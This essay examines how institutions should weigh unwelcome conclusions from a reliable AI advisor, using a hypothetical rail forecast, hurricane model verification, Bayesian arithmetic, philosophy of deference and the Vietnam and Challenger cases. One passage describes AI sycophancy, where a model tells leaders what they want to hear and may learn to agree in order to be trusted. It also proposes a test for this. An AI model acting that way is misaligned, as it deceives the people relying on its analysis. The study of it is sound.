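# How institutions should respond when a trusted AI advisor reaches conclusions they reject

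## What does it mean for an institution to reject a trusted AI advisor's conclusion?

Institutions that take expert advice sometimes dislike what they hear and must decide how to respond. Philosophers, political scientists and psychologists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with human experts in mind, but it now arises with AI as well. Weather services, investment funds and government departments use AI systems for forecasts and analysis, and a few of these systems have records good enough that ignoring them is risky. Here, a trusted AI advisor is an AI system whose analysis an institution has good reason to rely on, usually because it has been accurate in the past, but the decision stays with a minister, a board or an agency head.

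A transport ministry might announce that a new rail line will open on time next June, while the AI system it uses to forecast when its construction projects will finish puts the chance of a late opening at 80%. The system has a good record. Its forecast is an unwelcome conclusion, meaning one that contradicts what the decision-maker believes, prefers or has already announced. If the ministry drops the June date because the system's forecasts have proved better than its own, it defers. Deference means adopting an advisor's judgment in place of one's own because the advisor is more reliable on the question. If the minister reads the forecast and keeps the June date, that is an override, a decision to act against the advisor's conclusion after receiving it. Keeping the date is not an override, though it is possibly worse, if the minister never received the forecast because the ministry didn't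 ask for it or officials left it out of the briefing.

The ministry is invented, but advisors of this kind exist. Network Rail (2020), the operator of Britain's railway infrastructure, tested forecasting software from the start-up nPlan on two projects worth over £3 billion together. The software compares, activity by activity, what past plans promised with what then happened. Two years later the Transpennine Route Upgrade, a multi-billion-pound programme in the north of England, intended to use nPlan's forecasts in place of the usual risk analysis, at least on the vendor's account as Jones (2022), in *UK rail turns to artificial intelligence*, reported it. A forecast of lateness should not shock anyone in this business. The ten biggest projects in the UK government's portfolio expect to deliver, on average, 57 months after the first estimate, according to McKinsey's *Impatient for infrastructure?*

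### Four reasons for refusing

Suppose the minister reads the 80% figure and refuses to move the date. The minister could have any of four reasons for refusing, and they are hard to tell apart from outside.

The ministry may dispute the facts. For example, a contractor may have agreed last Friday to add a night shift, while the advisor's data stop at the end of last month. The night shift is then private information, meaning a relevant fact that the decision-maker has and the advisor lacks. Officials can easily add the night shift to the data and run the forecast again. If the chance of delay falls to 30%, the ministry no longer has a reason to override the forecast. If it falls only to 75%, the night shift matters less than the ministry hoped, and the minister needs stronger evidence to reject the forecast. Some information can't be entered because it is secret or the software has no place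 for it. Officials then have to estimate its effect by hand, and they should write the estimate down so that somebody can check it in June.

The ministry may also accept the advisor's estimate of an 80% chance that the line will miss the June deadline, but keep the deadline because it weighs the goals differently. A public deadline keeps pressure on contractors, and the ministry may think a one-in-five chance of opening in June is worth the risk of embarrassment. Rerunning the model would waste time, since nobody disputes its output. Someone with the authority to make the trade-off needs to decide and answer for the decision. The disagreement doesn't justify changing the estimate. The ministry can hold contractors to June and still tell passengers that the line will probably open later.

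The US National Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, as the hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10 explains in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Computer models can swing back and forth with each new run, and it is hard to base evacuation orders on a forecast that moves every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, an AI model from Google DeepMind had the lowest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped about while the official one moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had homed in on the track faster. The forecasters therefore had a reason not to follow the model's every run, even though its average error was lower.

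A ministry may instead doubt the advisor itself, perhaps because the system has never forecast a line with this type of signalling, or because the developer replaced the underlying model in the spring. The ministry should then set the single forecast aside for the moment and check how well the advisor did on comparable projects, and whether the new version does as well as the old one on projects that have already finished. Doubt about the advisor also extends to its other forecasts. If the system is unreliable on new signalling, last month's favourable forecast for another line with the same equipment is unreliable too, and the ministry should stop quoting it.

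Finally, the institution may reject the conclusion just because it is inconvenient. The minister has made a promise and an election is coming. More analysis will not help, because none was missing. The institution needs someone who can tell the minister this, and the minister must then either act on the forecast or reject it openly.

Institutions rarely admit, though, that they are rejecting a conclusion because it is inconvenient. They usually make a claim about the facts or take a sudden interest in the model's flaws. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a British government example that didn't involve AI. In April 2022 the Ministry of Justice told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". The word did not fit the political mood, but government sources justified the change by claiming that softer language had damaged public confidence in the justice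 system. Gilbert could find no polling that had asked the public about this. As a rough test, the rail ministry can ask whether it would have raised the same objection to a forecast it liked. If nobody asked how old the data was when the advisor predicted an early opening, its age is probably not what bothers them now. The test is imperfect because someone with a bad motive can still raise a good objection. The night shift, for example, is worth entering whoever brings it up.

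### What trust in an advisor can rest on

A ministry that wants to know whether its doubts are fair needs some idea of why it trusted the system. The grounds for trust are broadly a scored record, an audit, and reasoning that people can check. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) has a similar list and adds the political condition that institutions with different affiliations should be able to verify an AI system's methods, so that trust in it does not depend on trusting one side.

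The scored record is easiest to see in hurricane forecasting. Every six hours the National Hurricane Center forecasts where a storm will be, and how strong, at intervals up to five days ahead. After the season its staff compare each forecast with what the storm did. In 2025 the Center used AI-based models in live operations for the first time, and Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, scored them beside the human forecasters. Their measure of skill is a percentage improvement over a baseline:

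skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Storm track forecasts are measured against a simple statistical model that uses past storms and the present storm's motion but no information about the current atmosphere. This baseline helps account for some seasons being easier to forecast than others. At 48 hours the official Atlantic forecasts missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72%, meaning their error was 72% smaller than the baseline's, which implies that the baseline missed by about 190. On this measure DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official Atlantic track forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and better than the official eastern Pacific forecast from 48 to 120 hours. Each comparison used the same storms at the same times. Local 10, using Franklin's figures, reported that by early September 2026 the model's lead over the official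 track forecast had reached as much as 30% at five days.

The rail advisor gives probabilities instead of positions on a map, so the first thing to check is calibration, or whether events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Events called 70% likely, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. The Hurricane Center checks its own staff this way. In 2025 they made 664 forecasts of the chance that a patch of disturbed Atlantic weather would become a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but the seven-day probabilities were too low in the 10 to 30% range.

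If the advisor is well calibrated, then of 50 past projects to which it gave about an 80% chance of delay, roughly 40 should have been late. Calibration alone is not enough, because where four-fifths of all projects run late, a system that gives every project an 80% chance of delay is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a troubled line from a healthy one. The ministry also has to check how much better the advisor does than that flat 80%, just as hurricane forecasters compare their forecasts with a baseline.

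A record like this needs many forecasts and quick outcomes. The Center issued 240 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, against about 325 in an average year, while a ministry may open only a handful of lines in a decade, and a foreign ministry faces still fewer comparable crises. An audit can partly make up for the lack of a long record. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested language models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, using over 60,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* reports that some widely used models leaned markedly towards escalation in a crisis, and that all the models recommended escalation more readily to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. A diplomat who knows this can read a hawkish recommendation with some suspicion. But the audit measures a general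 tendency and doesn't show whether escalation is right in a particular crisis. Its results also apply only to the versions tested, and developers replace their models often.

An institution can check an advisor's reasoning even when the advisor has no track record. If the rail advisor lists two tunnel sections without inspection certificates, an engineer can check whether the certificates are missing. That is the fact to check, because a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Hurricane forecasters have much less reasoning to check. Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster", who is used to seeing how a physics-based model gets from wind and pressure to a track.

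The Center made up for it with testing. Its science officer, Wallace Hogsett, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that staff and partners verified the AI tools before using them for any operational decision, then learned each tool's strengths and weaknesses over the season. Hogsett also values the AI models because they make different kinds of errors from the physics-based models, which gives forecasters an independent check. The AI models did well on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. Slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, rate DeepMind's track forecasts for that storm as comparable to the official ones or slightly better. Hogsett avoids concluding much from a single storm, which seems right.

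### Trust on one question and trust on the next

The same verification data show that a model can be reliable on one task and unreliable on another. DeepMind's model led in forecasting where a storm would go, but its lead did not fully extend to how strong the storm would be. In the eastern Pacific, it was the best single model for wind speed up to 48 hours ahead, but regional physics-based models beat it at longer range. The gap was larger for the European weather centre's AI model, which in 2025 came close to DeepMind's on track but did worse than simple climatology on intensity, so its skill by the formula above was negative. A forecaster who trusted it on wind speed because it was good on track would have badly underestimated dangerous storms. According to Local 10, its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in back tests on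 the 2025 season.

If trust in forecasts of one property of a hurricane doesn't carry over to forecasts of another, the rail ministry should give little weight to its advisor's record on opening dates when judging the advisor's passenger forecasts. That record is even less relevant to whether the line was worth building.

Many institutions now use AI analysis with a much thinner track record than the hurricane forecasters have. Chief Investment Officer's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* reports that Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund screens every company in its portfolio with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The fund's managers, quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, say the tools flag possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours of an investment, and that in "multiple instances" the fund sold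 before the wider market reacted. These are only the successes, and judging the tools' accuracy would also require counting the false alarms and the scandals they missed. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* reports 58 risk-based divestments for the year, but not how many began with an AI flag.

In Britain, the charity Nesta has piloted an AI tool that finds and summarises research for officials working on current policy questions. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. The US State Department has its own chatbot, and the US military used AI to help prioritise targets in its war on Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

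These uses differ in how visible a rejection would be. A fund manager who dismisses a fraud flag knows it, and auditors may later know it too. An official who asks for a summary gets no single conclusion to accept or refuse. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that the chatbot's output already reflects choices about what to include, leave out and present as consensus. The official can defer to all of those choices without noticing.

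### Two ways to be wrong

An institution can err by ignoring an advisor that is right or by obeying one that is wrong. Forethought warns that AI findings could be "insufficiently or excessively trusted". Measures that reduce one of these errors tend to make the other more likely.

Ignoring good advice can be very expensive. Gilbert recounts how the Ministry of Justice split the probation service in 2014 and handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which it would pay based on reoffending figures. Those figures take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a single company. The ministry ran no pilot, and probation staff objected. It had forecast £10.4 billion in benefits, but the number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

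Wrongly deferring to an advisor is harder to detect than wrongly overriding it. Suppose the rail advisor is wrong and the line could have opened in June, but the ministry follows the advice and postpones the opening to the following spring. Contractors who hear that the deadline has moved may slow down. The line then opens in the spring, so the forecast looks correct and the advisor's record improves. If the advisor is right and the ministry overrides it, the failure becomes public in June. A ministry that learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to conclude that it should have deferred.

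Both errors also assume that the advisor's answer does not depend on what the minister wants to hear. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user at the expense of accuracy. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce the answers that human raters or users prefer. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". The ministry would then never receive its unwelcome forecast, so it would have nothing to override. Forethought proposes that independent evaluators measure how much AI systems contradict themselves when talking to different audiences. The ministry could run a small version of this test by asking for the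 forecast twice, once with the minister's June announcement in the file and once without it.

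## How far should an unwelcome conclusion change an institution's mind?

If the rail ministry runs this test and gets the same forecast with and without the minister's announcement in the file, the advisor is probably not flattering anyone, though it may still be wrong. The ministry can then use Bayes' rule to work out how far it should move towards the forecast, based on what it believed beforehand and how much it trusts the advisor.

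### From 20% to 59%

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the ministry's officials put the chance of a late opening at 20%. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the advisor gives a verdict, "late" or "on time", instead of a percentage, and that it is right 85% of the time both for lines that will open late and for lines that won't. If it reports "late", the likelihood ratio is 85/15, or about 5.7, because it would give that verdict for 85% of the lines that will open late and 15% of the lines that won't. The odds of a late opening rise from 0.25 to about 1.4, a probability of about 59%.

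Given the advisor's warning, the chance that the line will open late is 59%, lower than the 85% many people would expect. Of 1,000 lines like this one, the officials expect 200 to open late, and the advisor correctly warns about 170 of them. It also gives false warnings about 120 of the 800 that open on time, so 170 of its 290 warnings are correct.

The same calculation can be reversed to show how much an official trusts the advisor. An official who hears "late" and raises their estimate only from 20% to 25% is treating the advisor as right about 57% of the time, only slightly better than a coin flip.

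### Reliable reports of unlikely things

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a claim's improbability should count against a reliable witness. Hume argued in his 1748 essay "Of Miracles" that it should. He wrote that "a wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence", and that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous still. Richard Price, who prepared Bayes's essay for publication, disagreed. He argued that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, the witness's report gives an event a nine-in-ten probability, however unlikely the event was before. Price's rule would move the ministry's estimate straight to 85%, because it ignores the 120 false warnings.

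Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter but finds a fault in his maxim. The maxim works for a yes-or-no medical test. If a condition affects one person in a million and the test errs once in a thousand, nearly all positive results are false, as Hume would expect. But the maxim fails for a newspaper that prints the right winning lottery number 99% of the time. With 10,000 tickets, any given ticket has a 0.01% chance of winning, far below the 1% chance of a misprint, so under Hume's maxim the holder of the printed number should disbelieve the paper. The holder should instead be 99% confident of having won, because a misprint could have produced any of thousands of wrong numbers and would hardly ever have produced this one. Millican therefore compares the probability of the event with the probability of a false report of that specific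 event.

In the ministry's case, the advisor would falsely report "late" for 15% of punctual lines. That is below the 20% chance of lateness, so the report makes lateness more likely than not. If the advisor instead forecast that the line would open exactly 23 weeks late, an official would repeat Hume's mistake by objecting that such a precise delay is very improbable, because a false report of that delay is also very improbable. The objection would have some force if the advisor had a habit of forecasting 23 weeks.

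### When the advisor itself is in doubt

The ministry can't be sure that the 85% still holds if, for example, the developer replaced the model in the spring. Let it be 80% sure that the advisor is that good and otherwise think it no better than a coin. Of 1,000 lines, the advisor then reports "late" for 332:

| | Line is late | Line is on time | All "late" reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor is good | 136 | 96 | 232 |
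| Advisor is no better than a coin | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 156 | 176 | 332 |

The 136, for instance, comes from the 800 cases in which the advisor is good. The line is late in 160 of them, and the advisor gives a warning in 85% of those.

Of the 332 warnings, 156 come true, so the chance of lateness rises to about 47% instead of 59%. The ministry's trust in the advisor also falls from 80% to about 70%, because only 232 of the 332 warnings come from a good advisor. A report of "on time" would have raised trust to about 85%.

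Given what the ministry believes, it is rational to trust the advisor less after this warning, even though the line hasn't opened and nobody has found an error. Most lines open on time, so a good advisor would report "late" only 29% of the time, which makes a warning more typical of a useless advisor, who would report "late" half the time, like a coin flip. People often judge each other this way. In an example from Merdes and colleagues, Anna believes that childhood vaccination doesn't cause autism, and sees a distant acquaintance on social media endorse the claim that it does. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less.

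An official who moves to 47% when the simpler sum gives 59% is therefore not necessarily reasoning badly. Noor and Yang (2026) prove in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* that people who keep all the properties of Bayesian updating except one behave like Bayesians who are unsure how the reports come about. The property these people lack is that a report's rarity makes no difference if the likelihood ratio is unchanged. Rarity does matter to a ministry that doubts its advisor. If a good advisor gave warnings only a tenth as often, at the same ratio of 85 to 15, while a useless one still gave them half the time, a warning would raise the chance of lateness only to about 27%.

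### How an institution can abuse the fall in trust

The ministry can also misuse this arithmetic to ignore its advisor while appearing reasonable. For example, an official can count the same doubt twice. The 47% already allows for the possibility that the advisor is useless. If the official sees that trust has fallen from 80% to 70% and redoes the original calculation with the lower figure, the estimated chance of lateness drops to 42% without any new evidence.

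A bigger danger is that the 20% was too low, because a ministry that is too optimistic about its projects will be too suspicious of any advisor that corrects it. If the officials had started at 60%, which is not outlandish for a large railway project, the same report would have raised their estimate of the chance of lateness to 84% and their trust in the advisor to 82%.

The suspicion also compounds. Suppose the advisor reports "late" for five separate lines, and officials had put each line's chance of being late at 20%. Their trust in the advisor falls to 70%, then 57%, 44%, 31% and 21%, before any line has opened. But if 60% of lines were really late, a good advisor would be about twice as likely as a coin to give five warnings in a row. Unless the ministry considers that its own 20% may be too low, it will blame the advisor every time.

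Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls a similar error bootstrapping. Two friends who think themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the results. A friend who claims a 70% chance of being right in every disagreement will end up very confident of being the better judge, with no evidence except the disagreements. Elga's remedy is to assess the other person's reliability while setting aside one's own reasoning about the disputed question. The ministry can do this by basing its starting estimate on how often comparable lines have opened late. If the 20% comes from the project plan the advisor disputes, it can't also serve as evidence against the advisor.

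Outcomes are a better guide to the advisor's reliability than disagreement. If the line opens late, the table puts trust in the advisor at 136 out of 156, or 87%. If it opens on time, trust falls to 96 out of 176, or 55%. The ministry gets this correction only if somebody scores the forecast in June. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, by von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, distinguishes trust based on outcomes from trust based on the listener's own beliefs, and mentions "disastrous recent results" for a leading model of the second kind. An advisor that gains by being trusted might also learn to agree with the ministry, but the ministry can go wrong even if the advisor never learns to do this.

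### Acting without believing

With a 47% chance of delay, the minister can still honestly say the line will probably open on time, but the ministry should prepare for a delay if preparing is cheap enough.

Suppose keeping replacement buses under contract costs £1 million and saves £4 million if the line is late. If the chance of lateness is p, the expected gain in millions is 4p − 1, which is positive when p is above 25%. The contract would lose £0.2 million on average at the pre-report estimate of 20%, but gain about £0.9 million at the new estimate of 47%. The report should therefore change what the ministry does, even though the minister can still believe the line will probably be on time.

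The threshold also means that officials who disagree sharply about how far to trust the advisor can still agree to sign the bus contract. If the ministry's starting estimate of the chance of lateness was 20%, it should sign as long as it thinks the advisor has more than about a 20% chance of being good. At the original 80% trust, doing nothing would be justified only if officials had put the chance of lateness below about 9% before the report arrived.

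The threshold depends on the decision. If moving the public date costs £3 million in embarrassment and lost pressure on contractors, but saves £4 million when the line is late, the ministry should move it only if the chance of the line being late is above 75%. So it can reasonably sign the bus contract and keep the June date.

### Should the advisor's judgment replace the ministry's own?

In all these calculations, the ministry weighs the advisor's report against its own view. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks someone who recognises an authority should not do this. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) quotes a formulation in which an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons". Philosophers call this preemption. The officials wouldn't have to forget their reasons for expecting a June opening, but they would stop giving them weight. Zagzebski compares this to stopping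 at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

The main argument for preemption, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. Suppose the officials are right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, the advisor is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 36 questions in 100, and the advisor will be right in 71% of those disagreements. If the officials follow their own judgment when they disagree, without further evidence, they reduce their chance of being right from 71% to 29%.

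Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green on about 75% of trials, as if they could tell when red was coming. They are right only about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that this doesn't establish preemption. An official who weighed all the evidence, and found that the advisor's forecast always outweighed the rest, would score just as well as one who discarded everything else. An official who followed the advisor except when its answer was highly doubtful would do better still. In the ministry's case, exceptions improve the results if the officials are right more than half the time when they overrule the advisor, assuming that both kinds of error are equally harmful. Raz's argument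 assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", but officials often have some.

Preemption also has trouble with absurd advice. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answers that patients trust the doctor less than their own belief that this is too many. Lackey replies that a patient who compares the two is weighing evidence after all. In practice, an institution that stops collecting its own evidence also has nothing to fall back on if it later loses faith in the authority. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that these problems are worse with AI because a system may give no sign of hesitation and no reasons a user can examine.

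Elga's view falls between the two positions. Elga defines treating someone as an expert as adopting their probability as your own. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, you do too. This is appropriate when the advisor is calibrated and has seen everything in the ministry's file. If such an advisor gives an 80% chance of delay, the ministry should adopt that figure rather than average it with its own 20%, because the advisor has already considered the evidence behind the 20%.

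If I have secretly been seeding the clouds, though, the forecaster lacks a fact that I have. I should then believe what the forecaster would believe if told about the seeding. Elga calls this treating the advisor as a guru:

my probability = the advisor's probability, given my extra information

The ministry does this when it adds the contractor's new night shift to the data and reruns the forecast. It is much easier with software than with a person, who may be reluctant to back down.

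Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If a weather forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, listeners should conclude that the forecaster was crazy. For disagreements with ordinary advisors, Elga would ask how likely a person thought, before working through the question, that they would be right if a disagreement arose in these circumstances. The circumstances can include how absurd the other answer seems. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can reasonably be confident, since answers that look that wrong usually are.

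A minister can't justify rejecting every unwelcome forecast just by finding it absurd, because Elga's test depends on how such disagreements can be expected to turn out. If the ministry has called ten forecasts absurd and five of them came true, finding the next one absurd is no reason to favour its own side.

Lackey's own view is that expert judgment is always one more piece of evidence, as it is for jurors who hear expert witnesses from both sides. On this view an expert should be able to explain the conclusion and answer challenges, which gives an institution something to assess besides the track record. Lange adapts the idea to AI. The user defers by default but withholds deference when

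- the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated,
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

One objection to the evidence view is that officials may double count by adding reasons the advisor has already used. Jäger doesn't think this is always a mistake. Learning that an authority relies on the same reason as you do may be evidence that the reason is good. But if the advisor has read the contractor's progress report, officials who treat that report and the advisor's forecast as independent will end up too confident.

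The more serious objection for a ministry is that the people weighing the advice may be biased. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who warns that someone worried about their own bias can keep reflecting until they have rationalised good advice away. Lackey's argument for weighing the advice is logically stronger, but Sliwa's worry applies to a minister facing an election.

Hexsel partially defends preemption, arguing that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority, but only in a limited range of cases. In practice this is close to Lange's default with exceptions, and it is hard to recognise a genuine exception.

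### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula in 1954. A formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. An observer then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should drop the prediction, even though the formula is more accurate than the observer on ordinary evenings. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can verify one, and it obviously makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

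Meehl did not think such cases were common, and most objections to a forecast are much weaker. Suppose the rail advisor gives an 80% chance of delay, or odds of 4 to 1. A new fact would lower that to 50% if, among projects with the same forecast, it were four times as common in punctual ones as in late ones. It would have to be more than twelve times as common to bring the chance below 25%, the threshold for the bus contract.

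A broken leg would pass easily, but the night shift might not, because contractors often add night shifts when they are behind. If night shifts are more common on late projects, as they could be, this one should raise the estimate. Officials who know a reassuring fact should therefore ask how often they have seen it on projects that went wrong. Records of real overrides can show whether people choose their exceptions well.

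### Checking only the bad news

An institution that handles each conclusion sensibly can still distort the whole set through one-sided scrutiny, which means checking unwelcome conclusions harder than welcome ones. Suppose an advisor gives a ministry 100 welcome and 100 unwelcome conclusions, and 15 of each are wrong. The ministry checks only the unwelcome ones, catches 10 of the errors and withdraws those conclusions. That leaves 15 errors among the welcome conclusions and 5 among the unwelcome ones.

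| | Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome conclusions | 15 | 15 |
| Unwelcome conclusions | 15 | 5 |

The checks were competent, and they cut the total number of errors from 30 to 20. But the errors were evenly split before, and now three-quarters of them favor the ministry. If the ministry had divided the same effort equally and caught five errors on each side, it would also have had 20 left, with 10 on each side.

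The officials are also likely to misjudge which conclusions to trust. After the checks, 85 of the 100 welcome conclusions are right (85%), compared with 85 of the 90 remaining unwelcome ones (94%), so the ministry should now have more confidence in the unwelcome conclusions that remain.

This assumes the checks never reject a correct conclusion. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten of the 85 correct warnings, the ministry loses eight or nine, nearly as many as the errors it catches.

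The extra checks make sense when an unwelcome conclusion is also improbable, because surprising conclusions are more often wrong. With the ministry's original figures and 80% trust, a report of "late" is wrong 53% of the time and a report of "on time" only about 7%, so it makes sense to check the warnings first. But an unwelcome conclusion can also be the likely one. If comparable lines usually open behind schedule, a forecast of a June opening needs the most checking.

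## What happened when human experts told leaders what they did not want to hear?

In 1963 the US government checked its own intelligence estimate on Vietnam in this one-sided way. That February, analysts from the intelligence agencies agreed on a draft that described weak leadership and poor morale in the South Vietnamese army. They expected the struggle to be long and costly at best. John McCone, the director of the CIA, sent the draft back and told the analysts to consult "the people who know Vietnam best". Most of the people he named were running the war effort that the analysts had criticised.

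Ford, a CIA officer who had helped write the draft, describes what followed in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. His role makes him well informed but not neutral. The American commander in Saigon wanted the estimate to acknowledge "steady and notable progress", and the Army's chief of staff thought the passage on poor leadership was overstated. Ford's colleagues held firm. One of them pointed out that nearly every officer returning from the field agreed with the draft in private, though such views seldom reached official reports. But the senior board above them gave way, and the final version, dated 17 April, opened with the judgment that Communist progress "has been blunted and that the situation is improving". Three weeks later riots broke out in Hue, and by November South Vietnam's president had been killed in a coup. McCone apologised to the head of the estimates office.

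McCone had good reason to distrust the analysts. In September 1962 they had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, while he had correctly suspected that it would. An advisor who has just made an error that large deserves less trust. But McCone then gave more weight to people who were evaluating their own work. He also sent a CIA officer, Chester Cooper, to see Vietnam for himself, and Cooper came back with a hopeful view that he later abandoned. Even sending a new observer was little help while commanders in Saigon were filtering out bad news before it left the country.

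The softened estimate did more harm than an ignored one would have, because leaders believed it. It agreed with them.

### Bombing the North

By 1964 few people in Washington thought the war was going well, and the argument had moved on to whether bombing North Vietnam would save the South. Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the State Department, thought it would. Twelve officials from several agencies worked nights and weekends on the question and concluded on 1 March that bombing probably would not make the North call off the war. Before they finished, Rostow told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that bombing could do so. Ford found nothing in the files to show that Rusk ever learned of the team's conclusion.

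The Joint Chiefs of Staff tested the idea of bombing the North in a war game that April. In the game, the North responded by sending more troops into the South. A second game in September ended in a stalemate. Its players included the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president's national security adviser, so top officials knew the result, but planning for the bombing went on as before.

In November a panel of intelligence officers advised a White House working group that bombing would probably fail. Most North Vietnamese lived in more or less self-sufficient villages, and losing the country's few factories would hardly change their lives. When Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the group's chairman, William Bundy, briefed President Johnson on 19 November, none of them mentioned the panel's doubts, and the group's final report also left them out. By early March 1965 American planes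 were systematically bombing the North and the first Marines had landed.

Perhaps it would not have mattered much if Johnson had heard the panel. That December he cabled his ambassador that he had never felt the war would be won from the air, and he went ahead with bombing and ground troops together. Ford gives several reasons why the analysts had so little effect. Leaders believed that losing Vietnam would bring down the rest of Southeast Asia. They remembered the mistake over Cuba. South Vietnam had seven governments in 1964, and the president had to act on that instability, whereas analysts only had to describe it. Ford imagines Kennedy and Johnson hearing "you can't win" and replying that they had to. That is partly a disagreement about goals, which no estimate could have settled.

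The agencies sometimes asked for advice after the decision had been made. The National Security Council wrote the domino theory into formal policy in March 1964, and the White House asked the CIA's estimators about it some weeks later. The estimators replied in June that most of East Asia would probably not fall quickly, but policy didn't change.

Secrecy could also keep advice from people who might have used it. In September 1967 the CIA director, Richard Helms, sent Johnson a private assessment that the risks of losing in Vietnam were probably more limited than most people had argued. McNamara was still defense secretary, but he first saw the paper decades later, in an archive, while researching a book about the war.

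### Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would probably launch the next morning at about 26°F. They feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints too stiff to seal them before hot gas got through.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, used testimony to reconstruct the teleconference held the evening before the launch. Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any previous flight. On that flight, a year earlier, more soot had blown past the seals than on any other. But soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F, and when asked to quantify the danger, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't.

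George Hardy of NASA's Marshall center said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but said he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation, although by Boisjoly's account no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

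Lund later explained the change of mind to the commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were safe, but that night it tried, unsuccessfully, to show that they would fail.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) estimated from the 23 earlier flights with usable records that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. A 13% risk is nowhere near safe, but nobody could have proved in advance that the joint would fail. On the same evidence, the shuttle flies if the engineers must prove danger but stays on the ground if the managers must prove safety.

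The evidence was also better than anyone on the call realised. The participants compared only the flights with damaged seals and found damage at both warm and cold temperatures. Dalal and colleagues included the undamaged flights as well and found that all four flights below 65°F had damage in these joints, compared with only three of the other 19.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, then decided not to pass the warning to the next level. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, and discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior and the launch director all told the commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Mulloy argued that the problem belonged at his level, since no launch rule forbade launching in the cold and Thiokol had withdrawn its objection. The launch director testified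 that they would not have launched if they had known. Hindsight may have influenced his answer, since seven people had died, but he had the authority to stop the countdown and could have used it if he had been told.

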